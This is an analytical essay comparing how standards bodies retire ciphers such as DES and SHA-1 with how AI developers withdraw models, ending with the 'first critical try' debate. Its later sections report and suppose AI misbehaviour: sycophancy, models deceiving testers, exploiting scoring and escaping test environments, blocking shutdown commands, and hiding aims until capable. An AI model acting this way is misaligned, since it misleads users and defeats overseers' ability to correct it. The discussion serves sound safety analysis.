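A standards body usually retires an algorithm in four steps. It first warns users about a weakness. It then deprecates the algorithm from a set date, meaning people may still use it but should be moving to a replacement. Organisations then run the old and new algorithms side by side while they replace their equipment. Finally, the body removes its approval.

NIST reaffirmed the DES cipher in 1983, 1987 and 1993, although Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. NIST changed its verdict only after a real machine found a key in 1998. NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) restricted DES to existing systems and recommended Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys, until AES was ready.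 NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) withdrew the standard in May 2005 and gave federal agencies two more years to stop using it. Triple DES was also a temporary measure, but according to Encryption Consulting it was not officially phased out until 2024, 23 years after AES became a standard.

SHA-1 is a hash function from 1995 that many signature schemes relied on. Anyone who can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash value, can get a harmless message signed and attach the signature to the other one. In 2005 cryptographers announced a way to find collisions that was faster than trial and error but still too slow to carry out. A year later, NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest (NIST, 2022).

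| Step | DES | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attack | 1998 | 2005 |
| Official warning | 1999 | 2006 |
| Restricted or deprecated | 2000, existing systems only | 2011, for new signatures |
| Replacements running alongside | Triple DES, then AES | SHA-2, then SHA-3 |
| Approval ends | 2007 | end of 2030 (planned) |
| Years from attack to removal | 9 | 25 |

The 25 years for SHA-1 were less dangerous than they sound, because NIST kept it longest for uses that do not depend on collisions, such as generating random numbers. NIST expects that people may still need it after 2030 to handle old data. But the most exposed use, in the certificates that vouch for the identity of websites, ended only just in time. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017, according to SecurityWeek. The next month, researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google disclosed the first practical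 way to make collisions, according to Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022).

SHA-1's users had 12 years between the theoretical attack and the practical one, but nobody can count on such an interval now. The best attack on 13 rounds of LEA required far too much work for anyone to carry out, and the next one took less than an hour on a desktop computer.

Adding a new algorithm also gives little protection until people remove the old one. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root (the master key behind a chain of certificates), every device that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it already trusts the replacement. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force many browsers and servers to fall back to 512-bit RSA keys, left over from US export rules of the 1990s. The attack worked even though both sides supported much stronger keys, because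 the weak ones were still enabled.

### The move to post-quantum standards

The next retirement also had a long schedule. On 27 October 2026, NIST published its final timetable for RSA and elliptic curves, both of which a large quantum computer could break. It deprecates them at every key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). Federal agencies have earlier milestones, in 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Five weeks later, on 3 December, NIST said it would have to be more aggressive, after the AI companies' undisclosed findings had prompted the NSA's warning.

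The NSA's call applies to national security systems. It asks operators to list the public-key algorithms they use and sort out equipment they cannot patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An existing rule requires new purchases for these systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's push on the day of the NSA's call (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

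Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems much earlier, in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. They had previously expected to take several more years. Google's target is 2029. Since Anthropic and OpenAI know what the weaknesses are, their haste is some evidence that the danger is serious, though both also have reputations to protect.

Upgrading too quickly could also cause harm. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that important systems could go down during the change. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has kept its date of 1 January 2031 for the most important work and still recommends a measured pace for most users. That pace seems reasonable for a shop's website, but much less so for a foreign ministry.

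A replacement can also turn out weaker than what it replaces. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that in 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it advised those who had not moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum algorithms. The NSA's latest guidance still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the most common elliptic curves are weak. If that is right, some organisations that followed the 2005 advice promptly are now worse off than those that ignored it.

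### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

A hybrid key exchange protects against choosing the wrong replacement. Two computers agree on one secret with an old method and another with a new method, then feed both secrets into a hash function to produce the key they use. An attacker has to break both methods to learn the key. If each method has a 10% chance of failing while the data still matters, and the failures are independent, the hybrid has a 1% chance of failing.

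In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of SIKE and an elliptic-curve method on real web traffic. When SIKE was broken in 2022, the elliptic curve still protected that traffic. But the most common hybrid today pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, this hybrid is now little stronger than ML-KEM alone, just as everyone is being told to rely on ML-KEM. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more kinds of scheme, which would give designers more to combine.

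The other form of insurance is crypto agility, which NIST (2025) defines as the ability to change algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and ongoing operations. Hurst suggests asking a vendor how to change the algorithm that a device uses to check its own software updates. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, it is better to learn that before signing the contract. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

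### Traffic that someone has already recorded

Replacing a cipher cannot protect a message that an attacker has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it once they can. This has worked before. US codebreakers began studying recorded Soviet telegrams in 1943 and were still decrypting them decades later.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years until an organisation finishes its migration, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old method. Some data will be exposed too early if

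*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 30 years, needs five years to migrate, and has 15 years before an attack becomes practical. The last records it sends under the old method will become readable 20 years too soon. If it migrates in six months, far fewer records will be at risk, but any that an attacker has copied by then will still be exposed once the attack becomes practical.

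How much this matters depends on how long the secret must be kept. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while few people will care who reads their shopping history in 75 years. An attacker has to forge a signature while somebody still accepts the old signature method, so withdrawing that method can prevent future forgeries, although withdrawing a cipher cannot make a stolen conversation secret again.

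### Withdrawing an AI model

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it much faster than NIST can retire an algorithm. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users noticed at once. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and finished in about a day.

OpenAI said that the update had passed its automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had staged the release, but its measurements during the trial could not reveal the fault.

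In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts after a change to its instructions. xAI said the faulty code was live for 16 hours before the company removed it. Like the flattery, this fault was easy to see, and the company had a working earlier version to restore. A model that inserted subtle flaws into software might draw no complaints for months, and nobody would know which version to restore.

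People also come to depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, including some who had treated the old model as a friend. OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. That dependence was mostly emotional. A hospital or power company that had built its work around one model would have stronger reasons to resist a sudden withdrawal, much as banks could not stop using DES immediately.

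A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Someone who keeps a copy of a dangerous model can use it against anyone, whereas someone who keeps using a broken cipher such as DES mainly endangers their own data and the data that others have entrusted to them.

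A withdrawn model may also have helped to build its successor. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model's preference for owls increased, even though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model, as models from one company often do. Developers who withdraw a model for a hidden fault would therefore have to check the code it wrote and every later model trained on its output.

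### The first critical try

All these withdrawals depend on people still being able to carry them out. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Developers can make as many mistakes as they like with weaker systems, but a mistake with this one would leave nobody to correct it.

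In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument by comparing AI with three difficult kinds of engineering.

Engineers test **space probes** on Earth, but the probes have to work where engineers can't reach them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave the effect of thruster firings in imperial units and another read the figures as metric. AI developers face a similar problem. They can test a model safely only while it is too weak to escape their control, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough to escape.

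**Nuclear reactors** can go from stable to explosive within a narrow margin. Each round of fission in a uranium reactor releases neutrons that trigger the next, and about 0.65% of them arrive late, by seconds on average. Operators can control the reaction because it depends on these late neutrons, which slow its growth. If each round is more than about 0.65% larger than the last, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a similar runaway process if AI systems improve AI systems faster than people can react.

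**Computer security** has to withstand attackers who search for rare flaws, which is also why Yudkowsky wants AI developers to have a security mindset.

Engineers in all three fields learned partly by losing probes, reactors and data. According to this argument, AI developers would not be able to learn from the most important failure, because they could not recover from it.

The comparison with probes is the most useful of the three, but it also shows that engineers can sometimes repair a system they cannot reach. In 2024 engineers restored Voyager 1 from about 24 billion kilometres away by moving some of its code out of a failed memory chip. This was possible because the probe could still receive commands. In 1982 controllers lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars when an update overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth, which left them unable to send a correction. Unlike a probe,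 a misaligned AI might have a reason to block commands, because people would use them to change its goals or shut it down.

### Three replies

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, responded to *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He shares much of Yudkowsky's worry but thinks the argument conflates having only one try at the critical moment, which may be true, with being unable to learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Weaker models can deceive their testers, exploit scoring rules and break out of test environments, and researchers can study each case and try repairs. The break-ins of July 2026 were a warning of this kind, although the problem was only partly fixed in OpenAI's next model.

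Developers can also stage deployment, giving a model little access at first and more as its record grows. The critical moment depends on what the model can access as well as how capable it is, so people have some control over when that moment comes. But the GPT-4o update shows that the usefulness of a stage depends on what developers measure during it.

The third reply is to make society better able to withstand failures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence.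 They think institutions have time to adapt and reform is worth the effort. Resilience might include offline backups, faster software repairs and laboratories that check who is ordering dangerous DNA. These measures would limit the damage from misuse and ordinary accidents whether or not Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and his critics agree that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. They disagree about how closely the last AI system that people can still correct will resemble the first one they can't. If the two are similar, the earlier system's failures are good evidence about the later one, developers can expand access in small steps, and society's defences will have faced something close to the real threat. If the later system is very different, because AI research has sped up or greater ability brings new kinds of behaviour, all three replies are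 much weaker.

Steady progress in capability supports the critics but does not prove them right. A model's abilities could grow smoothly while its behaviour changed abruptly, if it had behaved well only because it could not yet achieve its aims by misbehaving. Increasing capability in small steps therefore protects better against reckless models, which fail early and visibly, than against a model that conceals its aims.
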